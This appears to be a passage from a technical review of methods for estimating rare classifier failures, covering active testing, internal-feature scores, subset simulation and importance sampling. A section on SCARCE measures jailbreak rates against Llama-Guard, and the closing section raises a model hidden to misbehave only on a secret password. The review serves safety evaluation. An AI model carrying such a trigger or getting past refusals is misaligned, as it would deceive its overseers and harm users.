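| 7 and 1 swapped | 22.7% | 0.26 | 2.6 |
| 9 and 3 swapped | 20.9% | 0.34 | 2.1 |

Confidence does better on all three ordinary classifiers, and its advantage grows as errors become rarer. After the swap, confidence needs about three or four times as many labels as random sampling.

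The allocation explains most of this collapse. A classifier trained on swapped labels is confidently wrong about two of the ten digits, or roughly 20% of the pool. If all those errors fall among the most confident 80% of images, the classifier is wrong on a quarter of that stratum, which gets only a fifth of the labels. The variance per label is then 0.8² × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.2 = 0.60, compared with 0.16 for random sampling. This ratio of 3.75 is close to the 2.9 to 3.8 that Li and colleagues observed. If they had allocated labels in proportion to the size of each stratum, stratifying by the same misleading confidence values would have done slightly better than random sampling.

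The experiment shows the danger of relying heavily on a classifier's confidence when it may be confidently wrong. It provides less evidence about whether internal features can identify confident errors, because the feature method never flags any image as a likely failure.

That method also can't do much for rare events. At a rate of 0.001, a sample of 180 images contains 0.18 events on average. The number of events must be whole, so its variance can't be less than 0.18 × 0.82 if the estimate is unbiased. Even a perfect selection of this kind would therefore remove only 18% of the variance. Consistent with this, the saving on MNIST shrinks from 1.7 to 1.4 as the error rate falls from 6.9% to 1.3%. On ImageNet classifiers with error rates of 24% to 37%, the saving was between 1.8 and 2.3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit diminishes at about 99% accuracy and suggest switching to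 confidence there.

### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, used internal features to look for failures directly. They wanted a set of labels that would both estimate a classifier's accuracy and uncover many of its mistakes. Their method, DeepEST, labels one image at a time. With probability 0.8 it selects the image by score, using weights that take effect once the sample contains a suspicious image. Otherwise it selects uniformly at random. It then weights each failure to correct for the bias from uneven selection.

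They tried DeepEST with confidence, with the distance and likelihood versions of surprise adequacy (DSA and LSA), and with a combination of confidence and DSA. Each audit had 200 labels and a pool of 10,000 images, and they ran it 30 times. The label savings relative to random sampling were:

| Classifier and dataset | Error rate | Confidence | DSA | LSA | Confidence and DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
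| ConvNet5, MNIST | 0.95% | 0.81 | 1.32 | 2.51 | 7.86 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1.32% | 0.63 | 0.85 | 1.71 | 16.81 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 6.41% | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.51 |
| ConvNet12, CIFAR-10 | 19.34% | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 2.81 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Sampling by confidence found by far the most failures. On ConvNet5 it found 45 of the 95 failures in the pool, while random sampling found two. But its estimate of the error rate was less precise than random sampling's on all five classifiers, so the number of failures found would have been a poor basis for choosing a score to estimate that rate.

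Confidence can do much better than this on MNIST, where Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used it to get an almost eightfold saving at a similar error rate. They used a different network and sampling design, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between them is far larger than most differences between scores.

The individual figures are also rough because each comes from only 30 repetitions. The number of failures that random sampling found on LeNet-5 had a standard deviation of 2.06, where theory predicts 1.6. This excess, which arose by chance, makes every saving in that row about 1.6 times too large, so the 16.8 should be nearer 10. DeepEST always keeps a fifth of its draws uniform, so its variance should be at most about five times that of random sampling, but the reported 0.14 for confidence on CIFAR-10 implies seven times.

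Even so, a tenfold saving is large, and it seems to favour using both kinds of score together. The combination multiplies two numbers to get a probability that the prediction is correct:

P = P_c × (1 − P_d),

where P_c is the confidence and P_d is the DSA value, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the failure score is one minus P, an image with a confidence of 1 still gets a failure score of P_d. The distance therefore stops confident images from having almost no chance of selection, whether or not it says anything about which of them are wrong. This would explain why the combination found only 12 failures on ConvNet5, far fewer than confidence or DSA alone, and still gave the best estimate. Adding a small constant to the confidence score might have worked just as well. Guerriero and colleagues did not test that, so the result can't show that the features contributed information.

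The ConvNet5 results with larger labelling budgets are better evidence for the features. Sampling by confidence found the most failures in small samples, but levelled off once it had used up the low-confidence ones. With 400 and 800 labels, sampling by DSA found more. Some of the classifier's confident errors must therefore have had unusual internal features. An auditor would hope for this result, but it comes from a single network that made 95 errors, and the same pool would have contained only 10 at a failure rate of 0.001.

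### The same estimators for every score

*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a later study by the same group, comes closer to a fair comparison. It tested confidence, LSA and DSA with the same six sampling methods and budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. It used nine classifiers, three each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which gives 270 combinations of classifier, method and budget. None of the three scores needs labelled failures, and the only labels used outside the budget were for tuning the number of strata on MNIST.

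For each combination, they recorded which score gave the lowest root mean squared error over 30 repetitions, and which found the most failures:

| Score | Times with the most precise estimate | Times with the most failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 73 | 243 |
| LSA | 85 | 8 |
| DSA | 112 | 19 |

If the scores were equally good, each would win about 90 times. A spread as wide as 73, 85 and 112 would occur by chance only about once in 80 experiments, assuming the combinations are independent. The internal-feature scores therefore seem to have a real advantage here, but a count of wins doesn't show whether the margins were large enough to matter. On MNIST, most of the sampling methods performed similarly, with no statistically significant difference between them.

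DSA may also have won because it shifted the sample towards suspected failures much less than confidence did. One of the methods selects images in proportion to the score. With 200 labels on MNIST, it found an average of 70 failures using confidence and 25 using either LSA or DSA, while random sampling found 15. The square-root rule implies that selecting in proportion to a calibrated failure probability saves no labels compared with random sampling. A score that changes the selection less could therefore perform better even if it contained less information. Taking the square root of the confidence score, or converting all three scores to failure probabilities first, would have separated the quality of each score from how strongly it influenced the selection.

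The ranking of the methods fits this explanation. When the other methods used confidence, plain random sampling ranked third in how often it gave precise estimates. The two methods ahead of it use the score only to form strata, then sample at random within them. When the other methods used LSA or DSA, random sampling ranked below third.

The worst estimates came from a two-stage method that picks a stratum according to its total score and then an image at random within it. When the score was confidence, Guerriero and colleagues saw occasional jumps in the estimate, which they attributed to failures with high confidence. The median error stayed close to that of the other methods, so a typical audit would not have revealed the problem. The jumps did not appear in their MNIST examples with the surprise scores LSA and DSA. They infer that these scores are more robust to such failures, though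 mixing some uniform sampling into the method would also have limited the errors.

*DeepSample* also reruns the last-layer method of Li and colleagues. On one of the three CIFAR-100 classifiers, the method's error was larger with 800 labels than with 50, which should happen with an unbiased estimate only by chance. The argument that the method is unbiased assumes that the sample's features have the same distribution as the pool's, but a few hundred images can match that distribution only roughly.

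The classifiers in *DeepSample* were wrong on 5% to 43% of the images, so even the lowest error rate was about 50 times a failure rate of 0.001. At a rate of 0.001, random sampling with 200 labels would find 0.2 failures on average. If DSA had the same modest effect as it did on the MNIST sample, that average would rise to about 0.35, and most audits would still find no failures. DSA also may not perform best again on a retrained network, because *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy* reports that surprise values can be highly sensitive to the randomness of training.

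### A second model as the score

Another model's outputs can also reveal confident errors. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) train a second model, called a surrogate, and choose images to label with probability proportional to the audited classifier's expected loss under the surrogate's probabilities. For estimating the error rate, this expected loss is one minus the probability that the surrogate gives to the classifier's predicted class. They also give every image a minimum chance of selection.

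An auditor can use the same test labels to estimate the failure rate and to retrain the surrogate for later selections. The estimate weights each label based on how likely its image was to be selected at the time. The auditor could fit a probe on internal features in the same way.

Kossen and colleagues compared surrogates with the classifier's own entropy, an output score, but did not try such a probe. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 on only 250 images from Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of clothing photographs. Selecting images to label by the network's own entropy gave less precise estimates than random sampling. The best surrogate they tried was a random forest, a much simpler model. They suggest it succeeded because its mistakes differed from the network's, which helped it expose the network's errors.

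They then tested networks trained on full-sized datasets, using an ensemble of similar networks as the surrogate. The ensemble reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about four on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about two on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the classifier's own entropy underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude because the classifier was confidently wrong about them. The ensemble avoided most of these mistakes. Any comparison between output scores and internal features should therefore include a second model if the auditor can train one, since it may find the same confident errors.

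The fourfold saving is hard to apply to rare events for two reasons. Most of the experiments estimate average cross-entropy loss, to which every image contributes, whereas only the events contribute to an event rate. The savings are also calculated from median squared errors. A median does not reflect the few audits in which the sample includes a low-scoring failure with a huge weight, and for rare events those audits can account for most of the variance. In *DeepSample*, the two-stage method had a typical median error but one of the worst root mean squared errors.

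Kossen and colleagues also argue that selecting images in proportion to their expected loss is optimal when the labels are unknown. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, the square-root rule contradicts this, and selecting by expected loss should save no labels if the surrogate's probabilities are calibrated. They still report similar savings for accuracy on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the surrogate was not calibrated or because the median does not reflect the worst audits.

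Later papers also use a large pool and a small number of adaptively chosen labels. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that this line of work typically ignores every cost except labelling, which favours methods that train several extra networks. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the approach to language models. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) apply it to image classifiers, but their MNIST result uses only an output score.

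### Real features against shuffled ones

When adding internal features improves a result, the information in them may not be the cause. In DeepEST, for example, the distance may have helped only by keeping the scores of confident images above zero. Researchers can test this with a shuffled control, in which they give each image the features of another image and rerun the experiment with everything else unchanged. The shuffled features have the same range and number of dimensions but no longer contain information about the image they are attached to. If the real features do better, the difference comes from the information they contain about individual images.

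Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (September 2026) used this control in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*. They wanted to choose images for retraining an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and names each one. They tested it on everyday scenes from COCO 2017 and driving scenes from BDD100K.

They first fitted an estimator that predicts whether each box is right and, if not, what kind of error it is. One version used the detector's outputs and the position and size of the box, and the other also used internal features. They scored both versions by the area under the precision–recall curve, adjusted for how common each kind of error is. They compared them in 16 conditions, which combined two datasets, two pairs of random seeds and four stages of retraining.

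| Kind of error | Conditions in which features helped, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Box on empty background | 16 |
| Duplicate box | 16 |
| Badly placed box | 16 |
| Wrong class and badly placed | 12 |
| Wrong class only | 2 |

Averaged over all kinds of error, the features helped in 15 of the 16 conditions. But they helped in only two for boxes in the right place with the wrong class, the closest equivalent to an image classifier's mistake. The gains came mainly from kinds of error that an image classifier doesn't make. The 16 conditions are also not independent, since the four stages of each run reused the same 375 evaluation images.

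Features also did little to improve calibration. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved in only 4 of the 16 conditions, so the gain in ranking would not help an auditor who wants to estimate the failure rate by averaging the scores.

Nakaya and colleagues ran the shuffled control in a separate experiment. They started from a detector trained on 10% of the images, chose another 5% in four ways, retrained the detector each time and measured its average precision. Three of the ways used estimated errors, based on the outputs with real features, the outputs alone or the outputs with shuffled features. The fourth ignored errors and picked images whose features were unlike those already labelled. To shuffle the features, they exchanged those of each box with those of another box of the same predicted class and similar size, then refitted the error estimator.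 This preserves the features' information about class and size, so the control isolates information beyond those two.

On BDD100K, the real features did worse than the shuffled ones by 0.095 percentage points and worse than the outputs alone by 0.019 points. The shuffled features therefore beat the outputs alone by 0.076 points, although they contain no information about the particular box. Differences this small are probably noise, and Nakaya and colleagues trained only one detector for each version. They conclude that the comparison can't separate the effects of the components.

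On COCO, the version with real features performed best of the four. But it replaced only 264 images in a random draw of nearly 5,800, so more than 95% of its selection was random. Random selection also did well on COCO in their longer experiments, and beat their method with one of the two pairs of seeds. Some of the method's 0.625-point lead over the unusual-features selection may therefore come from replacing so few images. This is hard to check because they did not recover the number of replacements for the other versions.

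The shuffled control was also less strict than it could have been, because all four versions matched images using groups based partly on the real features. Even the version with outputs alone therefore benefited from some feature information.

None of these results is an estimate of an error rate. The study's results on BDD100K show that retraining and auditing need different images. The images selected for unusual features contained 8,642 errors per 100 images, compared with 8,320 for the error-based method, but led to a worse detector. An auditor would also need to know each image's chance of selection, which a procedure that swaps images by comparing priorities doesn't provide.

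Errors were common, with more than 80 wrong boxes per image, because the detector kept up to 100 boxes with confidence values as low as 0.001. A pedestrian whom the detector missed completely has no box and so no features, which means the method cannot score the event that matters most in the running example. The error estimator also needed 1,500 labelled images on top of the counted budget. The versions with real features, shuffled features and outputs alone all used these images, so the comparison among the three is fair in this respect. However, an auditor limited to 1,000 labels could not label that many images.

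An audit experiment could use the same control with a more direct measure, the error in the estimated failure rate. Researchers would use the same labels to fit one probe to the outputs and real features, one to the outputs and shuffled features, and one to the outputs alone. They would need all three because shuffled features add noise that a probe can overfit when labelled events are few, so real features might beat shuffled ones and still do worse than the outputs alone.

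### A direct test on existing data

It may be possible to test estimates of rates near 0.001 with an existing dataset. The CIFAR-10 classifier in *ShiftGuard* made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. Ten classes allow 90 possible confusions of one class with another, so the average confusion occurred about eight times, a rate of 0.0008. Researchers could treat each confusion as a separate rare event and estimate its rate with an event-specific output score and with a feature score. All the images are already labeled, so they could repeat the audit thousands of times.

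Eight events are too few to judge the scores on any single confusion, but averaging over the 90 confusions and several retrained networks would help. Researchers could also test prior correction by removing most of the images of some classes from the pool and using the new class frequencies in both scores.

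## Rare failures over inputs that can be generated at will

An auditor can test how random noise affects a classifier without labeling new images. The auditor starts with one photograph of a pedestrian that the classifier gets right and uses software to add noise to its pixels. If the noise is mild, every noisy copy still shows a pedestrian, so running the classifier on a copy is enough to tell whether it fails. The software can make as many copies as the auditor likes, so the test is limited only by the number of times the auditor can run the classifier.

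The result is the probability of failure for that photograph under that noise. It is informative about the event rate in deployment only if the noise resembles what the cameras produce and the auditor repeats the test on many representative photographs. Each test can take a lot of computation. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, plain random sampling needs about 10 million runs to reach a relative standard error of 10%.

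### Splitting a small probability

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced *subset simulation* in 2001 to estimate how often engineered structures fail. It replaces one very small probability with a product of larger ones, and it needs a score that rises as an input gets closer to failing. For a classifier, the usual score is an output margin, such as the largest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the right class. The classifier fails exactly when this margin is above zero.

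The auditor proceeds in stages:

1. Make 1,000 noisy copies, run the classifier on them, and set a threshold that the 100 highest margins exceed.
2. Use those 100 copies to generate 900 more that also exceed the threshold.
3. Set a higher threshold that 100 of the new 1,000 exceed, and continue until the threshold reaches zero.
4. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

| Stage | Copies considered | Next threshold | Share above it |
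|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All noisy copies | −4.0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Those with a margin above −4.0 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Those with a margin above −1.5 | 0 (failure) | 0.1 |

The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the procedure takes 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 runs.

The second step uses a Markov chain, a sequence of small random changes. With Gaussian noise, the auditor can combine the noise z of a surviving copy with fresh noise ξ,

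z′ = √(1 − β²) z + βξ,

where a small β makes a small change. This keeps the noise distribution the same. If the new copy's margin is above the threshold, it joins the sample. Otherwise the old copy counts again.

If all the copies were independent, each share of 0.1 would have a squared relative error of 0.9/100 = 0.009. Over three stages these errors add up to 0.027, which is a relative standard error of 16%. Plain sampling would need about 37,000 runs to match that. The advantage grows quickly as failures become rarer. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ would take six stages and 5,500 runs for an error of 23%, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs. Copies from the same chain resemble one another, so the real errors are larger.

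The method also depends on the score rising gradually. Suppose half of the failures come from noise patterns that push the margin from −6 to above zero in one small step. The first threshold removes most of the copies near those patterns, and the later chains will rarely reach the failures. A typical run would then give an estimate of about half the true probability. A score that started rising further away from such failures would help, and internal features might provide one.

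### Distances instead of margins

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the handcrafted score with a distance in a learned representation. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a *ruler* measures how close that list is to those of known failures. One ruler measures position along the line from the average normal image to the average failure. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance to the failures. The rest of the procedure is ordinary subset simulation.

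They tested it on MNIST digits with random perturbations. For each digit, they ran the classifier on a million perturbed copies to get a reference value. They compared 13 rulers on 50 digits whose predictions changed under perturbation, and then tested the best five on 100 other digits. These are the results for two of the five and for standard subset simulation:

| Method | Average estimate | Average absolute error | False positives | False negatives | Runs per digit |
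|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre line, rotated by 90° | 0.004025 | 0.0000114 | 33 | 1 | 667,040 |
| Mahalanobis distance to failures | 0.004029 | 0.0000148 | 20 | 0 | 714,960 |
| Standard subset simulation | 0.009636 | 0.00572 | 70 | 0 | 447,160 |

The average reference value was 0.004026. The standard method overestimated the probability by a factor of 2.4, and the learned rulers' errors were about 400 to 500 times smaller than that method's error.

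But failures with an average probability of 0.004 are not very rare. Plain sampling reaches a 10% relative error at that rate with about 25,000 runs. SCARCE used about two thirds as many runs as the million-sample reference, and plain sampling with as many runs as SCARCE would probably have been about as accurate. If the failures were spread equally over 5 to 30 of the digits, plain sampling's average error would have been roughly 0.00001 to 0.00003.

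SCARCE also agrees with the reference more closely than expected. The false positives appear to be digits that had no failures in their million copies but for which a method reported a positive probability. The standard method had 70 of them, so at most 30 digits had any failures in the reference. If those 30 had equal failure rates, chance variation in the reference would give even a perfect method an average error of about 0.000028, more than twice SCARCE's error. Either a handful of digits account for nearly all the failures, or the estimates are not independent of the reference samples. Some of the false positives may not be mistakes, since a digit with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁷ would usually have no failures in a million copies.

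### Was the baseline using the best output score?

Wang and colleagues took the settings of their baseline from SAFARI, a method for testing whether explanations of a model's predictions are robust. They don't state which score the baseline used. They attribute the baseline's errors to a badly calibrated threshold that classifies too many inputs as failures.

The best wrong class's score minus the right class's score would not have this problem at the last stage, because this margin is positive exactly when the image is misclassified. A distance has no such natural threshold. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that subset simulation gives the right probability only if the final event coincides with the true failure, so a ruler's threshold has to be fitted to known failures. Their result shows only that a fitted ruler beats a baseline with a bad threshold. A fair comparison would test their rulers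 against a well-tuned margin with the same number of runs.

The MNIST test also doesn't measure what the classifier's own internal features contain, because the encoder was a separate network trained to separate normal images from failing ones. Training the encoder requires examples of failures. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, a million random copies contain no failure about 90% of the time, so the auditor would have to find failures another way before training it.

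SCARCE has a guarantee that holds even if the auditor stops early. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never more than 1/δ times the true probability of the stage it has reached. For 95% confidence, this allows a twentyfold overestimate. The inequality therefore gives a lower bound on the true probability, a twentieth of the estimate, although Wang and colleagues describe the reported value as a valid upper bound. It doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the truth, which is the error a safety auditor would worry about. The proof also assumes that the stages don't overestimate on average, which adaptive thresholds don't guarantee.

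### Where the distances failed

The same paper applies the method to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. The rulers use the hidden states of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that judges whether a response is unsafe. Mahalanobis distance, one of the five best rulers on MNIST, had an average relative error of 57% on jailbreaks. The rotated centre line, the most accurate ruler on MNIST, had an average error of about 40 times the reference value.

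Wang and colleagues traced the Mahalanobis failure to 56 of the 64 dimensions, which were almost entirely noise. The inverse covariance gives such dimensions very large weight. Increasing the sample from 20,000 to 500,000 reduced the random variation but left the estimate at about 0.7 times the reference.

A simpler measure, the position along the direction in which the hidden states vary most, gave an average error of 2.6% against the reference values. Those values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the 2.6% doesn't show how close the estimates were to the true values. This version also multiplies the estimate by a correction factor, the measure's precision divided by its recall, both calculated from labelled responses. When the attack style changed, the old factor gave an estimate 42% too low. A new factor, fitted to labelled examples of the new style, brought the estimate within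 3%.

A logistic regression was the ruler that best separated jailbreaks from other responses by a standard measure, but it had an average error of 115%. Ordinary responses that cross the threshold can cause such errors. If one user in 1,000 is attacking the model, and ordinary responses cross the threshold a thousandth as often as attackers' responses do, the ordinary responses double the estimate. So few cases barely change a measure of average separation.

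This test also had an output score available, because Wang and colleagues define a jailbreak as a response to which Llama-Guard gives an unsafe probability above 0.80. That probability could have guided the stages, with a final threshold of 0.80 to match the event exactly, but they compared their rulers only with one another and with the reference.

### Noisy traffic signs

An older method uses the images themselves to learn where to look for failures. In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tested MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7% accuracy on a German benchmark. They took one correctly classified sign from each class and added Gaussian noise to every pixel.

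The guide is a small separate network that predicts whether the classifier will fail on an image. After training on 40,000 images without noise, it was right 96.5% of the time. If the images had the benchmark's usual mix, always predicting success would have been more accurate, at about 98.7%.

The next step is to find the mildest noise that the guide predicts will cause a failure. The search then excludes the region beyond that point and repeats. Arief and colleagues stopped after 100 points, which took 72 hours, although they say the full number of such points is much larger. They drew new noise centred on these points and used importance sampling to correct for the changed distribution.

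| Noise level | Failure probability | Runs, plain sampling | Runs, Deep Importance Sampling | Estimate relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00086 | 90,239 | 44,204 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.000002 | 18,181,798 | 418,983 | 1.02 |

Arief and colleagues report these run counts for a relative error of 10%. At the lower noise level, the method needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling. However, the plain-sampling figure seems too low, because 18 million runs at a failure probability of 0.000002 produce about 36 failures and a relative error of about 17%. Reaching 10% would take about 50 million runs, which would make the saving larger.

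The run count excludes the 72-hour search. A machine that classifies 200 of these small images a second could finish 50 million plain runs in less time. The search would save time with a slower classifier, but larger images would also make the search harder. The experiment has no version guided by MicronNet's own margin, so it can't show whether a separate network was worth training.

### The same score with a better sampler

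*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score and changes how the sampler uses it. The method draws a batch of inputs, keeps the highest-scoring fraction, fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to them, and draws the next batch from that mixture. Once the batches reach the failure threshold, the method refines the mixture and uses it for importance sampling.

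A mixture that fits the observed failures too tightly can ruin the estimate. Suppose inputs follow a standard normal distribution and an input fails when it exceeds 4. The normal distribution that best fits the failures has a mean of 4.23 and a variance of only 0.047. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of f²/p over the failures, where f is the original density and p the new one. For a new distribution with mean μ and variance σ², this ratio is proportional to

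exp(−x² + (x − μ)² / (2σ²)).

If σ² is below ½, the second term eventually outweighs the first and the integral is infinite. Lorek and colleagues therefore require every component of the final mixture to have a covariance greater than half the original covariance in every direction.

Their neural-network test perturbs weights rather than images. They scaled 62 groups of weights in a ResNet-18 by random factors and counted a failure when the average loss on 24 images rose by more than 5.16. The failure probability was about 0.00006. With 100,000 samples, estimates from one version of the mixture method had a relative standard deviation of 0.7% across 20 repetitions, compared with 49% for subset simulation. Plain sampling should have about 41%, since it would produce only six failures on average.

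Subset simulation should do much better than that. With 20,000 runs in each of five stages, the formula for independent samples gives an error of about 4%. Correlation between the samples raises this error, but a result worse than plain sampling suggests that the chains worked badly. Every method used the same score, so the gap must come from the samplers. Part of SCARCE's advantage over its baseline could have a similar cause.

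The ResNet test is also easier than it looks, because Lorek and colleagues replaced the change in loss with a linear approximation to save computing time. This approximation is a weighted sum of independent Gaussian variables, so it is also Gaussian, and a formula gives the exact failure probability without sampling. The test shows that the sampler works in 62 dimensions, but not that it works on the irregular failure regions of a real network.

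The variance guarantee doesn't ensure a useful estimate either. Another method that met the same condition gave estimates from 0.0000037 to 0.0011 on this test, a nearly three hundredfold range.

### Searching and extrapolating in language models

The clearest comparison of methods comes from small language models, where Wu and Hilton (2025) could check the estimates. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they estimated how often a model's most likely next token (a word or part of a word) was one particular target token. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words.

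For each combination, they ran the model on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and use importance sampling to correct for the search. One uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit, and makes them more likely at each position independently. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, favouring those with a high target logit, so it can also find tokens that produce the target only in combination. Both are guided by an output score but need access to the model's gradients.

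The other two methods extrapolate, so they don't need to find a single failure. The simpler one fits a Gaussian to the gap between the target's logit and the largest logit, then uses the fit to estimate the probability that the gap closes. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits each vector of activations just before the logits into a part along one direction and a remainder. It chooses the split so that the two parts are uncorrelated, and treats them as independent. It can then combine every first part with every remainder, so 65,536 runs give 4.3 billion artificial samples.

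Suppose the target appears only when both parts take extreme values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, the target's probability is 10⁻⁸. The 65,536 runs would contain six or seven extreme values of each part and probably no input with both, but about 43 of the artificial samples would combine them. Independence is a strong assumption. If 1% of the inputs with an extreme first part also had an extreme remainder, the true probability would be 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the estimate. The real runs would probably still contain no input with both, so they would not reveal the error.

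Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7, and one ten times too high costs 1.4. Both search methods beat quadratic logit decomposition, which in turn beat the Gaussian curve. The Gaussian curve was barely better than giving the same best-fitting number for every token. The gradient method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there.

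Unlike many image experiments, Wu and Hilton's test gave every method the same budget and held back four of the eight kinds of input until the methods were finished. The results on those four were similar to those on the first four. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens, which an auditor wouldn't have. The ranking therefore shows how informative the estimates were after this adjustment, and the unadjusted estimates could be much worse.

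It also doesn't show that logits contain more information than internal activations. These models have 512 activations before the last layer and 48,262 logits, so the logits should preserve nearly everything in those activations. The methods differed in how they used the information, and searching for real examples worked better than extrapolating from typical ones.

Wu and Hilton still want to develop methods based on activations. A search has to find an input that causes the event, so it will estimate a probability of zero if such inputs are hard enough to find. In the extreme case of a model that misbehaves only when the input contains a long secret password, an extrapolation might still detect that the model is capable of the behaviour. Their test favoured the search methods because a search could often find the events it used.

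Their other reason concerns training a model to lower the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this would amount to finding harmful inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. Training with an estimate based on activations could instead lower the risk from inputs that nobody has found. So far this is a hope for better methods, since the extrapolations they tested were less accurate than importance sampling.
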